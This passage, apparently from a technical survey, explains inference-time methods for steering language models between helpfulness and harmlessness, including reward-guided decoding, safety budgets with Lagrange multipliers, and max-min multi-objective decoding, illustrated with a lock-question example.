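ARGS runs the reward model k times per token. With k at 10 and a reward model much smaller than the base model, replies took 1.9 times as long to generate. Several objectives could be combined as a weighted sum of rewards, with another k evaluations per token for each added reward model. The original experiments used one reward model, trained on annotators' judgments of which reply was more helpful and harmless overall. Those judgments therefore already set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the weight w controls only how strongly the combined reward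 affects generation.

### Controlled Decoding: learning the value function

The prefix scorers of Mudgal and colleagues estimate the value function directly. They return values for all candidate tokens in a single call, so steering token by token requires one extra model call per token. Blockwise selection takes more computation because the base model has to generate every candidate block, but the scorer runs only once per candidate.

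The estimates can be poor. Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers by having them pick the preferred of two complete replies, using data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorers were right 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied their training signal and 50% for guessing. Steering token by token with these scorers improved little on other methods. Blockwise selection improved on them substantially but still fell short of best-of-N. When the objective was simply the length of the reply, which a program can measure exactly, blockwise selection matched best-of-N. This suggests that the quality of the scores limited the method more than the search did.

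Mudgal and colleagues also combined objectives. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer, so they added a second scorer for length with a negative weight. This returned length to normal without any retraining, but it lowered the win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness. Scorers trained with one base model also worked on larger ones. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) applies the same approach to models that describe images. It combines a reward for not mentioning absent objects with another for mentioning objects that are present, and the user sets their relative weight. On safety, Mudgal and colleagues advise extreme caution because they saw alignment techniques behave inconsistently.

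### GenARM: a reward for every token

Xu and colleagues change the form of the reward model so that it scores each token from the start. Their reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of a reply is the sum of its log probabilities:

r(y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | prompt, earlier tokens)

Training uses the same pairs of complete replies and essentially the same formula as before. To rank the replies in each pair correctly, the model has to spread the credit or blame over individual tokens. In two answers about dealing with people who disagree, a model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

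Xu and colleagues prove that writing a reward as a log probability does not limit which tilted distributions it can produce. Subtracting log Σ exp(r), taken over all possible replies to the prompt, turns any reward r(y) into a log probability. This shifts the reward by the same amount for every reply to that prompt, so the tilted distribution is unchanged. The proof covers complete replies and does not show how easily training will find the right token scores.

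For several objectives, Xu and colleagues train one such model each and sample the next token from

P(v) ∝ π(v) · Π π_i(v)^(α_i/β)

where π_i is the reward model for objective i, α_i is its weight, and π and β are the base model and the strength of the KL penalty, as before. This is a product of experts in which, unlike in MOD, the base model always keeps its own place.

Suppose that in the lock example the base model is equally likely to begin with "Burglars" or "Sorry". The helpfulness model gives them 80% and 20%, and the harmlessness model gives them 30% and 70%. With both exponents at 1, the combined probability of "Burglars" is 63%. Doubling the harmlessness exponent reduces that to 42%.

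Each token takes one pass through the base model and one through each reward model. With a single reward, GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, slightly faster than ARGS. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's replies in 65% of comparisons with ARGS and preferred those of ARGS in 26%. GenARM did about as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of retraining on preferences, winning 48% of comparisons and losing 45%. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO brings to the larger model, without training the larger model.

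In the two-objective test, Xu and colleagues varied the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in steps and had GPT-4 judge replies to 500 prompts. GenARM gave a better Pareto front than merging the parameters of specialised models, and one comparable to retraining for each weighting. When a user asked how to post tweets that appear to come from the president, a model trained only on helpfulness explained how, and a model trained only on harmlessness refused. With equal weights, GenARM advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. This is better than choosing at random between answering and refusing, but it is a single example. The two objectives again needed different scales, so the exponent on helpfulness ran from 0 to 1 while the exponent on harmlessness ran from 5 to 0.

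### Separate scorers or a single one

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, raise two objections to GenARM. Every objective adds another model to run, and reward models that have never been trained together may conflict when their outputs are added, so that the reply does not match the weights. They train one reward model on all the objectives and give it the weights as an input. The weights determine a small matrix W, which enters the model's parameters as

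θ = θ₀ + s · B W A

where θ₀ holds the original parameters, s is a scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices learned in training. Changing the weights changes only part of W, so a single model covers every balance. Lin and colleagues report a closer match to the requested weights than GenARM achieves, at a lower cost, and they use a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 65-billion-parameter base model. *UniARM* (2026) pursues the same aim of a single reward model.

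In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) train a separate small value model for each objective, add the values using the user's weights, and use the total to tilt the base model's probabilities. They train in rounds, each of which improves the steered model's reward after the KL penalty. In their experiments, MAVIS reached a better Pareto front than both combinations of separately fine-tuned models and a single value model that takes the weights as an input.

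Each paper thus finds that its own design performs better. In practice, a single scorer takes less compute to run, while separate scorers make it easier to add objectives. The same trade-off exists between a single retrained model and MOD. Work from 2026 still uses separate scorers. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), for example, starts from one token-level reward model per objective and a list of user weights.

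### Scoring reasoning steps

Solutions to maths problems divide naturally into steps, which are longer than a token but shorter than the whole reply. A process reward model scores each step. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains such models for objectives that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct, and for those it can't, such as whether an explanation is engaging.

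For accuracy, they complete the solution several times from each step and check the final answers. The training target for step t is the average over these completions of

r_t + γ^(n−t) · z

where r_t rates the step itself, z is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, n is the number of steps and γ is a discount below 1. A step thus earns credit both for being sound and for leading to a correct answer. For engagement, a step counts as good if a language model acting as judge approves most of the completions. In tutoring, where a completion would require a real student, the judge rates the conversation so far. General questions have no clear steps, so there Shen and colleagues fall back on ordinary reward models applied to partial replies, with the mismatch that troubles ARGS.

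During generation, the program proposes several versions of the next step and keeps the highest-scoring one. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1. For accuracy in maths, the table shows the model trained on the target above.

| Task | Score that guides the choice | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | None | 0.685 | 0.513 |
| Maths | Accuracy | 0.799 | 0.455 |
| Maths | Engagement | 0.701 | 0.719 |
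| Tutoring | None | 0.640 | 0.338 |
| Tutoring | Accuracy | 0.713 | 0.266 |
| Tutoring | Engagement | 0.651 | 0.466 |

In tutoring, selecting for accuracy cut engagement by a fifth, although Shen and colleagues describe the objective not selected for as staying close to its original level. Other objectives improved together. On general questions, selecting for honesty raised the truthfulness score from 0.190 to 0.338, slightly more than selecting for truthfulness did. However, reward models both guided and graded these replies.

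In these tests, only one score at a time guides the choice of steps. The user's weights apply instead to a retrained model with a separate output layer for each objective, and the program adds the layers' logits in the proportions the user sets. With equal weights, this model scored 0.725 for accuracy and 0.873 for engagement in maths. Adding selection by accuracy changed these scores to 0.800 and 0.855. The same selection on the original model gave the same accuracy but an engagement score of only 0.455. Training therefore removed most of the conflict between the two objectives, which steering alone had not done.

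Selecting among five candidates per step took 39 seconds in the timing test, about four times as long as random sampling. It would have taken 165 seconds if the program had reprocessed the whole text at every step instead of storing the model's intermediate results. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to define a step. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and uses it to select blocks of text. With a final weighted vote, this method made better use of extra computation than best-of-N, but it handles only one objective.

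### What each added objective costs

The designs differ most in how the resources they need grow with the number of objectives. The table shows these requirements for three objectives, each with its own score, and assumes that COLD and Mix and Match can use ready-made scorers.

| Method | Models to train | Work during generation |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | None | 2,000 updates of the whole draft, each using all three scores |
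| Mix and Match | None | 8 to 15 proposals per word, each using all three scores |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | 3 reward models | 1 base model pass and 30 reward evaluations per token |
| Controlled Decoding, by token | 3 value functions | 1 base model pass and 3 scorer calls per token |
| Controlled Decoding, 6 blocks of 32 tokens | 3 value functions | 6 base model passes per token kept, and 18 scorer calls per block |
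| GenARM | 3 reward models | 1 base model pass and 3 reward model passes per token |
| PARM | 1 reward model | 1 base model pass and 1 reward model pass per token |

The later methods make it practical for users to choose their own weights, so a student can ask for more engagement and an engineer for more accuracy from the same base model. But the published tests show only that the controls work over a range of settings. In COLD, ARGS and GenARM, researchers picked the weights or tested a series of values. They did not ask users to choose weights and judge whether the replies were what they wanted.

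*MATO* (2026) points out that fixed weights can also let one preference dominate a reply while neglecting others. It shifts weight towards the neglected objectives during generation, with a setting that limits how far the weights may move from the user's choice. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* also supports user control, but separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. If safety is one of those constraints, a limit on harm should determine its weight, not the user's preference.

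## Treating safety as a budget

Separately trained scores share no common scale, so a safety weight set by hand means little on its own. Deciding how much harm is tolerable on average is easier, and a program can then compute the weight that keeps to that limit. The limit works like a budget, in that the system is as helpful as it can be while its expected harm stays within it. The limit also keeps its meaning when other parts of the system change. If a new reward model doubles every helpfulness score, a hand-set safety weight loses half its relative strength, but recomputing the weight brings expected harm back to the limit.

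### From weights to limits

An early version of this idea applied limits to one text at a time. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, describe MuCoLa, which revises a whole draft using gradients and noise, much as COLD does. The user sets a threshold for each requirement instead of a weight, for example that a classifier's estimated probability of toxicity must stay below 0.01. The energy of a draft y is

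E(y) = −log P(y) + Σ λ_i (f_i(y) − ε_i)

where P is the base model's probability, f_i measures how badly the draft fails requirement i, ε_i is the threshold and λ_i is a multiplier that acts as the weight. As long as the draft breaks a threshold, the program keeps raising that multiplier. Once the draft is within the threshold, the multiplier falls towards zero and only fluency counts.

Kumar and colleagues ran MuCoLa on the toxicity test used for DExperts. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 8.8%, compared with 11.8% for DExperts, and the text stayed closer to GPT-2's normal fluency. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced toxicity with little effect on fluency. But MuCoLa took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation, and a threshold cannot reconcile incompatible requirements. MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time when it had to write a positive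 text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) moved the limit from single texts to an average over many. It is a training method, but later work on generation uses its formulation. Annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately, and agreed with each other more often (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than annotators who gave one overall preference (61.7%). Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons and on labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe, so that a cost of zero marks the boundary between the two. They first state the goal as keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero, then relax it to a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible reply.

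During training, the multiplier on cost rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The researchers compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest weights improved safety at the expense of helpfulness, the lowest did the reverse, and the two in the middle, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the computed multiplier did. At the optimum the multiplier is a fixed weight, so in theory a developer who happened to pick that weight would get the same model, but the budget provides a way to find it.

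### Lagrangian Reward Augmentation

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the same budget to a model that nobody retrains. Let r be the reward model's score for a reply, c the cost model's score and τ the budget. Their method, LARA, looks for the steered distribution q that maximises

E[r] − β KL(q‖π), subject to E[c] ≤ τ

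with both averages taken over prompts as well as replies. The standard way to handle such a limit is to charge for cost at a rate λ, which cannot be negative. Each reply then has a net score of r − λc. For any fixed λ, the best distribution is the tilted distribution with the net score in place of the weighted sum:

p_λ(y) ∝ π(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β)

It remains to find λ. For a single prompt, the tilted distribution achieves a value of β log Z, where Z is its normalising constant. Averaging over prompts and adding back λτ for the cost that the budget allows gives

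g(λ) = β E[log Z(λ)] + λτ

This is called the dual function. For every λ, it is at least as high as the best value attainable within the budget, and its minimum equals that value as long as some distribution stays strictly within the budget. The problem is now to minimize a function of one variable rather than to choose a probability for every possible reply to every prompt.

The slope of the curve shows where to look:

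g′(λ) = τ − (expected cost at λ)

g″(λ) = (average variance of cost at λ) / β

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so the expected cost equals the budget. The second derivative is never negative, so the curve is convex, and expected cost can only fall or stay level as λ rises. A small increase in λ shifts probability from higher-cost replies to lower-cost ones, and the expected cost falls faster when the costs of the likely replies differ more. A binary search can therefore find λ by raising it when the expected cost is over the budget and lowering it when the expected cost is under. If the budget is already met at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

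In the lock example, let the cost of a reply be 1 minus its safety score. Requiring an expected safety of at least 0.5 then means a budget of τ = 0.5. With a helpfulness weight of 1 and β = 1, a search for the safety weight between 0 and 5 starts at 2.5, where expected safety is 0.58, higher than required. Expected safety is too low at both 1.25, where it is 0.36, and 1.875, where it is 0.47. Ten halvings locate the right weight, about 2.06, to within 0.005.

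A real system cannot list every reply, so LARA estimates the expected cost from a calibration set. It draws several replies per prompt from the base model and scores each one once. To test a value of λ, it weights each reply by exp((r − λc)/β) and takes the weighted average cost, so it doesn't need to generate new text. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. Because real prompts may differ from these, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the set, which took about two minutes, and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range.

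They also prove that the error in λ shrinks as the numbers of prompts and replies grow, but the bound is far too loose to justify using 20 replies per prompt. Even if both scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers only λ from 0 to 1, the theorem guarantees nothing with fewer than nine million replies per prompt. Only the experiments provide evidence that 20 are enough.

Economists call this multiplier a shadow price. It is the rate at which the best attainable result would improve if the developer loosened the budget slightly. In the lock example, raising the required safety from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces helpfulness by about 0.02 points, after allowing for the KL penalty. LARA uses the same multiplier for every prompt. At λ = 0.6, a reply that is one point more harmful than another must be 0.6 points more helpful to rank equally with it, whether the user asked about locks or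 explosives.

Two years earlier, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, had derived the same dual function for training. They used it to fix the multiplier in advance, so a single training run was enough. Their version allows several safety limits, each with its own multiplier, and the function to minimise stays convex.

### How LARA performed

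The main tests used two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, after basic training to follow instructions. For each prompt, the system drew 20 replies and returned the one with the highest net score. The table shows Llama's results as the budget became stricter, with lower costs indicating safer replies.

| Budget τ | Computed λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
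| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Out of reach |

The system met every achievable budget, which supports the calibration, but it was slightly stricter than necessary. Judging from the figures, a λ of about 0.4 would probably have been enough at a budget of −4. The required λ rises steeply as the budget approaches the safest average that the base model's replies allow. At λ = 17.4, a cost difference of 0.06 outweighs a full point of helpfulness, so the system is in effect choosing the safest reply regardless of how helpful it is.

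The budget for the main comparison was −4 for Llama, which gives λ = 0.6, and 0.8 for Qwen, which gives λ = 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues chose these figures based on what each base model already achieved, not on how much harm is tolerable. The figures also do not correspond to a known amount of harm, because the researchers describe training their cost models on comparisons alone. Adding 10 to the cost of every possible reply to a prompt would leave all comparisons unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the budget as a margin of improvement over the base model, which cancels any such shift. But a margin only guarantees that the steered model is safer than the base model, which may itself be dangerous.

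The comparison with other methods used 1,024 test prompts for Llama, and separate reward and cost models scored the replies. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing the best of 20 replies with LARA's λ did better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged. Its replies were more helpful than those from SafeDPO, a simpler retraining method, and about as harmless. With λ at 0 the replies were highly harmful, and with λ at 2.0 they were less helpful but only slightly safer. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its judgments differed little between the values of λ.

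LARA also tried its net score with methods that steer token by token, but the results were worse. By the reward model's scores, all of these methods were less helpful but more harmless than the unsteered model. ARGS did poorly, as expected given its trouble with unfinished text, and Controlled Decoding did best.

The budget has an exact meaning only when the system samples whole replies. To reproduce the tilted distribution one token at a time, a program would have to weight each candidate token by the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over every way the reply could continue. No program can compute that average, so token-level methods approximate it. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call λ a heuristic for these methods.

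The exact meaning holds only approximately for best-of-N too, because best-of-N always returns the response with the highest net score, though they treat it as a case where that meaning holds. In the lock example, the output of best-of-16 switches almost entirely from A to C as the safety weight passes 1, so no weight gives an expected safety of 0.5. Such jumps average out over thousands of varied prompts, which is probably why the budgets held in the tests.

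### SITAlign: good enough at every token

LARA fixes one multiplier in advance for all prompts, whereas SITAlign, presented in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), computes new ones at every token. The paper's case for thresholds draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1956 that people rarely maximise everything they care about. Instead, he said, they pursue one main goal and accept anything good enough on the rest, which he called satisficing. For a chat assistant, this means maximising helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold, since the user gains nothing when an already harmless reply scores higher for harmlessness.

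To test this, the researchers generated 20 replies per prompt with Zephyr-7B and used a reward model to score their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. This supports the idea that a score in the top third of the range is good enough in most cases, but almost one in ten of those replies could still be harmful. The −12 threshold is also specific to that reward model. For other models, the paper suggests finding the threshold with GPT-4's judgements or human feedback.

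At each step, SITAlign chooses the distribution q over the next token v that maximises

E[Q₁(v)] − β KL(q‖π), subject to E[Q_i(v)] ≥ b_i for every other objective i

where Q_i(v) is the value function for objective i if the reply continues with v, and b_i is the threshold. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with a multiplier for each threshold. Searching for the exact multipliers at every token would be too slow, so the program replaces the dual function with a quadratic approximation around λ = 0, whose lowest point a formula gives directly. If the formula gives a negative multiplier, the program sets it to zero, and that threshold has no effect on the token.

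The approximation is accurate when the multipliers are small, but it can be far from the correct value when a threshold requires strong steering. In the lock example, one quadratic step from zero on the exact dual function gives a weight of 3.1 instead of 2.06. SITAlign's formula adds a further error by approximating Z where the dual function contains log Z. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* proves a limit on how much the approximation can worsen results, but the proof allows the estimate to be wrong by as much as the largest possible multiplier, so it is little evidence of accuracy in practice.

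SITAlign estimates the values by taking the 10 most likely tokens, completing the reply from each one with an already tuned model, and scoring the results. These completions make it slow, like the earlier methods of this type.

The tests paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and the quality of summaries with their faithfulness. GPT-4 compared each steered reply with the base model's, and the win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which it judged the steered reply at least as good. The researchers set the threshold so that the second objective in each pair reached a win-tie rate of 50%. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's in the first test and about 10% higher in the second.

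MOD scored higher on harmlessness, however, so SITAlign reached a different balance rather than doing better on both objectives. MOD might have moved in the same direction with a lower weight on harmlessness. A test that varied the threshold gives a better argument for using one. As the threshold rose, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness kept falling. In one example of what a good balance can look like, both methods declined to say what tools would be needed to dismember a body, but SITAlign also suggested that anyone with a legitimate need to dispose of human remains should consult a funeral director or medical examiner.

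### What an average allows

At the computed weight of 2.06, the model responds to the lock question with the full answer A 34% of the time, the partial answer B 26% of the time and the refusal C 40% of the time. Expected safety is 0.5, as required, but about a third of the people who ask, including burglars, receive full instructions. A system that always gave B would violate the budget, because B's safety score is only 0.4. A system that is moderately cautious every time can have the same average safety as one that mixes reckless answers with refusals.

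*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation and shows that it also happens between prompts. If one reply has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average of −2.5 is within a budget of zero, although the second reply is unsafe. In the paper's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92 after Safe RLHF training, but only 76.7% of its replies were within the limit. A variant that penalises only costs above zero raised the share to 91.5%.

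When safety is averaged over all users, harmless questions make it easier to offset unsafe replies. Suppose half of all users ask the lock question and the other half ask questions to which every reply scores 1 for safety. A system with no safety weight then meets an average requirement of 0.59, and users who ask about the lock get the full answer 68% of the time. In principle, SITAlign prevents safe replies to some users from offsetting unsafe replies to others, because its thresholds apply separately within each reply. But each threshold limits only an expected value, so safer continuations can still offset an unsafe one.

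Defenders of budgets can reply that if a third is too many, the solution is a tighter budget. The next table shows how tightening it affects the lock question.

| Required expected safety | Safety weight | A, full answer | B, partial answer | C, refusal | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 34% | 26% | 40% | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 3.17 | 18% | 21% | 62% | 0.26 |
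| 0.9 | 4.96 | 4% | 10% | 86% | 0.08 |

Tightening the budget makes A less likely, but most of the probability taken from A goes to C. By the time A is down to 4%, the system refuses 86% of the time, and homeowners get almost no help. LARA's results with Llama also show that, beyond some point, the base model has no safer replies to choose from, so no weight can meet the budget.

It is better to change what the budget counts. If A has a cost of 1 and both B and C have a cost of 0, the expected cost is the share of unsafe replies, and a developer can cap it at 1%. The same binary search then gives λ = 5.3, with A at 1%, B at 68% and C at 31%. Pushing A that low with the graded safety score would mean refusing about 95% of the time, because that score also penalises B. A limit such as "one unsafe reply in a hundred" is also much easier to discuss than an average cost of −4.

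This version depends on a classifier that can tell safe replies from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified replies correctly 95.6% of the time in the first round, but only about 85% of the time in the next two, after they added prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. With that many errors, the true rate of unsafe replies could be much higher than a measured rate of 1%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit.

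The share of unsafe replies can also never reach zero this way. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that exponential weighting only makes low-scoring options less likely, whereas a filter removes them. A budget therefore suits harms that matter in total, such as occasional rudeness across a million conversations. It is much less suitable for dangerous instructions, because a user who can ask the same question a hundred times needs only one full answer.

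## Protecting the worst-served objective

Setting a budget requires knowing how much harm is tolerable, and setting weights requires knowing how much each objective matters. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) argue that the right weights are often unknown in practice. Shi and colleagues suggest searching for them on a sample of problems, but users may ask different questions from those in the sample. Other methods infer the weights from a user's demographic group or earlier conversations, which can be missing or misleading. Son and colleagues therefore propose raising whichever objective is doing worst, a rule that needs neither weights nor thresholds.

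This max-min rule is easiest to justify when every objective is essential. A refusal is useless to the homeowner who asks about the lock, and full instructions are dangerous if a burglar gets them, so doing well on one objective does not make up for failing the other. The rule also protects against choosing the wrong weights. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the weighted total can never be lower than the lowest score, so raising the lowest score raises the guaranteed minimum for any choice of weights.

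Researchers had already applied this idea in training, protecting the worst-served group of people instead of the worst-served objective. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward model trained on everyone's judgements learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences. If 80% of the judgements come from people who prefer brief answers 90% of the time, and the rest from people who prefer them 10% of the time, the model learns a 74% preference for brief answers, which serves the smaller group badly.

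### A game between the reply and the weights

Son and colleagues presented their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It writes a reply in blocks of tokens and treats the choice of each block as a game between two players. One player picks a distribution q over the possible next blocks. The other picks the weights w_i, which cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The first tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

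λ Σ w_i V_i(q) − KL(q‖π)

Here V_i(q) is the expected final score on objective i if q picks the next block and the base model π writes the rest. The setting λ = 1/β controls the strength of steering and is unrelated to the penalty per unit of harm in LARA. The second player always does best by putting all the weight on the lowest V_i, so the first player maximises the lowest expected score minus the KL penalty.

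Solving this directly would mean finding a probability for every possible block. But the expression is concave in q and linear in the weights, and for such games the minimax theorem guarantees the same result whichever player moves first. Suppose the weights come first. The best reply to any fixed weights is the tilted distribution, and its value is the logarithm of its normalising constant. What remains is to find the weights that minimise

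log Σ_z π(z) exp(λ Σ w_i V_i(z))

where z runs over the possible blocks. This function is convex, so a search that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest point, and with two objectives there is only one number to find. LARA's dual function has much the same form, but it also needs a budget.

The slope of the function with respect to w_i is λ times the expected score on objective i. At the minimum, all objectives with positive weight have equal expected scores, because otherwise shifting a little weight from one to another would lower the function's value. Any objective with zero weight has an expected score at least as high.

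In the lock example, if each complete reply is one block and λ is 1, the solution puts a weight of 0.04 on helpfulness and 0.96 on safety. Replies A, B and C then have probabilities of 35%, 30% and 35%, and the expected score is 0.47 on both objectives. Safety needs nearly all the weight because the base model favours A.

### From the game to a working method

RMOD cannot evaluate every possible block, so it draws K candidates from the base model. A value function for each objective, trained like those of Mudgal and colleagues, scores every candidate. The program starts with equal weights and repeats the update

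w_i ← w_i · exp(−η Σ_k π(z_k) · exp(λ S_k) · λ w_i V_i(z_k))

where z_k is the k-th candidate, S_k is its weighted total under the current weights, and η is the step size. An objective on which the candidates score well loses weight faster, so one that lags gains in relative terms. After a fixed number of updates, the program appends the candidate with the highest weighted total to the reply and starts again from there. The updates reuse the same scores, so they add almost nothing to the running time. If each block is a complete reply, RMOD becomes a version of best-of-N that chooses its own weights.

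Always taking the top candidate removes the randomness in the game's solution. If the candidates in the lock example include A, B and C, the exact weights at λ = 1 select C every time. RMOD can partly compensate for this in a longer reply because it recomputes the weights at every block. In one reply that Son and colleagues examined, the weight shifted mainly between safety and instruction-following as the predicted scores changed.

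Son and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.1 to 10. At low values the weights stayed nearly equal, and at high values they concentrated on the worst-served objective, which was harmlessness. The update rule is a more likely explanation than the one Son and colleagues give, which is that the optimal weights themselves behave this way. When λ is small, the exact solution puts all the weight on the objective that the base model serves worst. In the lock example at λ = 0.1, it puts 100% on safety, but one update with η = 1 raises safety's share only from 50% to 50.4%. At λ = 10, the exact solution puts 45% on helpfulness and 55% on safety. Each update is roughly proportional to λ, so a low λ leaves the weights close to where they started. In practice, raising λ therefore moves the weighting from nearly equal toward the max-min rule.

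### How RMOD performed

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, as the base model. The main baseline was the same block-by-block method with fixed equal weights. The table shows the reward on the worst-served objective in the helpfulness and harmlessness test, which used 1,024 prompts. GRPO and DPO are retraining methods, and both weight the two objectives equally here.

| Method | Tokens per block | Candidates | Worst-case reward |
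|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 16 | 16 | 1.27 |
| Equal weights | 16 | 16 | 1.12 |
| RMOD | 16 | 8 | 1.13 |
| Equal weights | 16 | 8 | 0.95 |
| RMOD | 256 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Equal weights | 256 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Base model retrained on RMOD's replies | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | – | 1 | 0.78 |
| DPO | – | 1 | 0.39 |

RMOD with 8 candidates did about as well as equal weights with 16, so adapting the weights helped about as much as doubling the number of candidates. Choosing among candidates more often during generation helped even more. Merged models and MOD, each tested at six weightings, scored below equal-weight decoding. Those comparisons favor RMOD somewhat, because MOD and merged models generate a single reply without selecting among candidates. Retraining the base model on 16,000 of RMOD's replies kept much of the benefit and removed the need for candidates, but it made the balance between objectives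 fixed again.

Son and colleagues also counted how often the lowest score of a steered reply beat the lowest score of the base model's reply. By this measure, RMOD outperformed the baselines by up to 20% on helpfulness and harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, a set of general requests scored on five objectives, RMOD won more than 57% of comparisons. Its win rates there were lowest with blocks of 4 tokens, possibly because value functions cannot distinguish such short continuations.

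The largest test had up to ten objectives, each a value such as autonomy, justice, compassion or the right to property. The model commented on a situation in one sentence, and a second model estimated how strongly the comment supported each value. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights at every number of values, by about the same margin. Both methods scored lower as the number of values grew. Some decline is unavoidable, since adding an objective can lower the minimum for a given reply but never raise it. When Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order, the worst-case reward was much lower with only two of them, which suggests that one value is particularly difficult.

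RMOD seems to have lowered scores on the other objectives only slightly. In one comparison on UltraFeedback, it greatly improved the worst score while losing a little on truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. When Son and colleagues removed safety and left only objectives that tend to rise together, RMOD averaged higher than equal weights on every objective. In one example of the trade-off, the model was asked what the ugliest part of its body was. With equal weights, its reply scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. With RMOD, the reply added advice for people who struggle with their body image and scored 1.41 and 1.15. The sum of the two scores was also higher, so the RMOD reply was better even when both objectives counted equally.

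### Fair on average or fair in each reply

"The worst-served objective" can mean the one with the lower expected score across replies or the one with the lower score within a single reply. Without the KL penalty, RMOD's game for the lock question maximises the lower of the two expected scores, which results in choosing A or C with equal probability. Choosing the reply whose lower score is highest results in B.

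| Policy | Lower of the two expected scores | Expected value of each reply's lower score |
|---|---|---|
| A or C by coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two rules differ in whether they average before or after taking the minimum. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) studies the same pair of rules for placing public facilities, where one minimises the highest expected cost to any person and the other minimises the expected value of the highest cost.

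The appropriate rule depends on who bears the outcome. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients. The same is true of someone who asks one question and reads one reply. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that democratic societies usually expect people to be treated equally in what actually happens, not only in the odds beforehand. These societies accept random assignment in some cases, notably in experiments, where treating people differently makes it possible to learn what works, but that justification doesn't apply to deciding how to answer a lock question by coin toss.

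Applying the minimum too finely is also risky. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes scoring a complete outcome from scoring every step and adding the results. A good reply can open with a warning and then give practical advice, so requiring each token to be both safe and helpful would penalise it. RMOD avoids this because its value functions predict the score of the finished reply. It also solves a separate game for every prompt, so safe answers to other users cannot offset a dangerous one, as they can under LARA's budget. But the game still averages over the possible replies to a prompt, whereas Son and colleagues base their reported win rates on each reply's own minimum.

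A developer who prefers the reply-by-reply rule can use each reply's lowest score as the only score in the tilted distribution. With β at 0.1, this gives B 96% of the probability, which no non-negative weighting of the two scores could achieve. But a nearly worthless reply that scored 0.1 on both objectives would rank above A and C.

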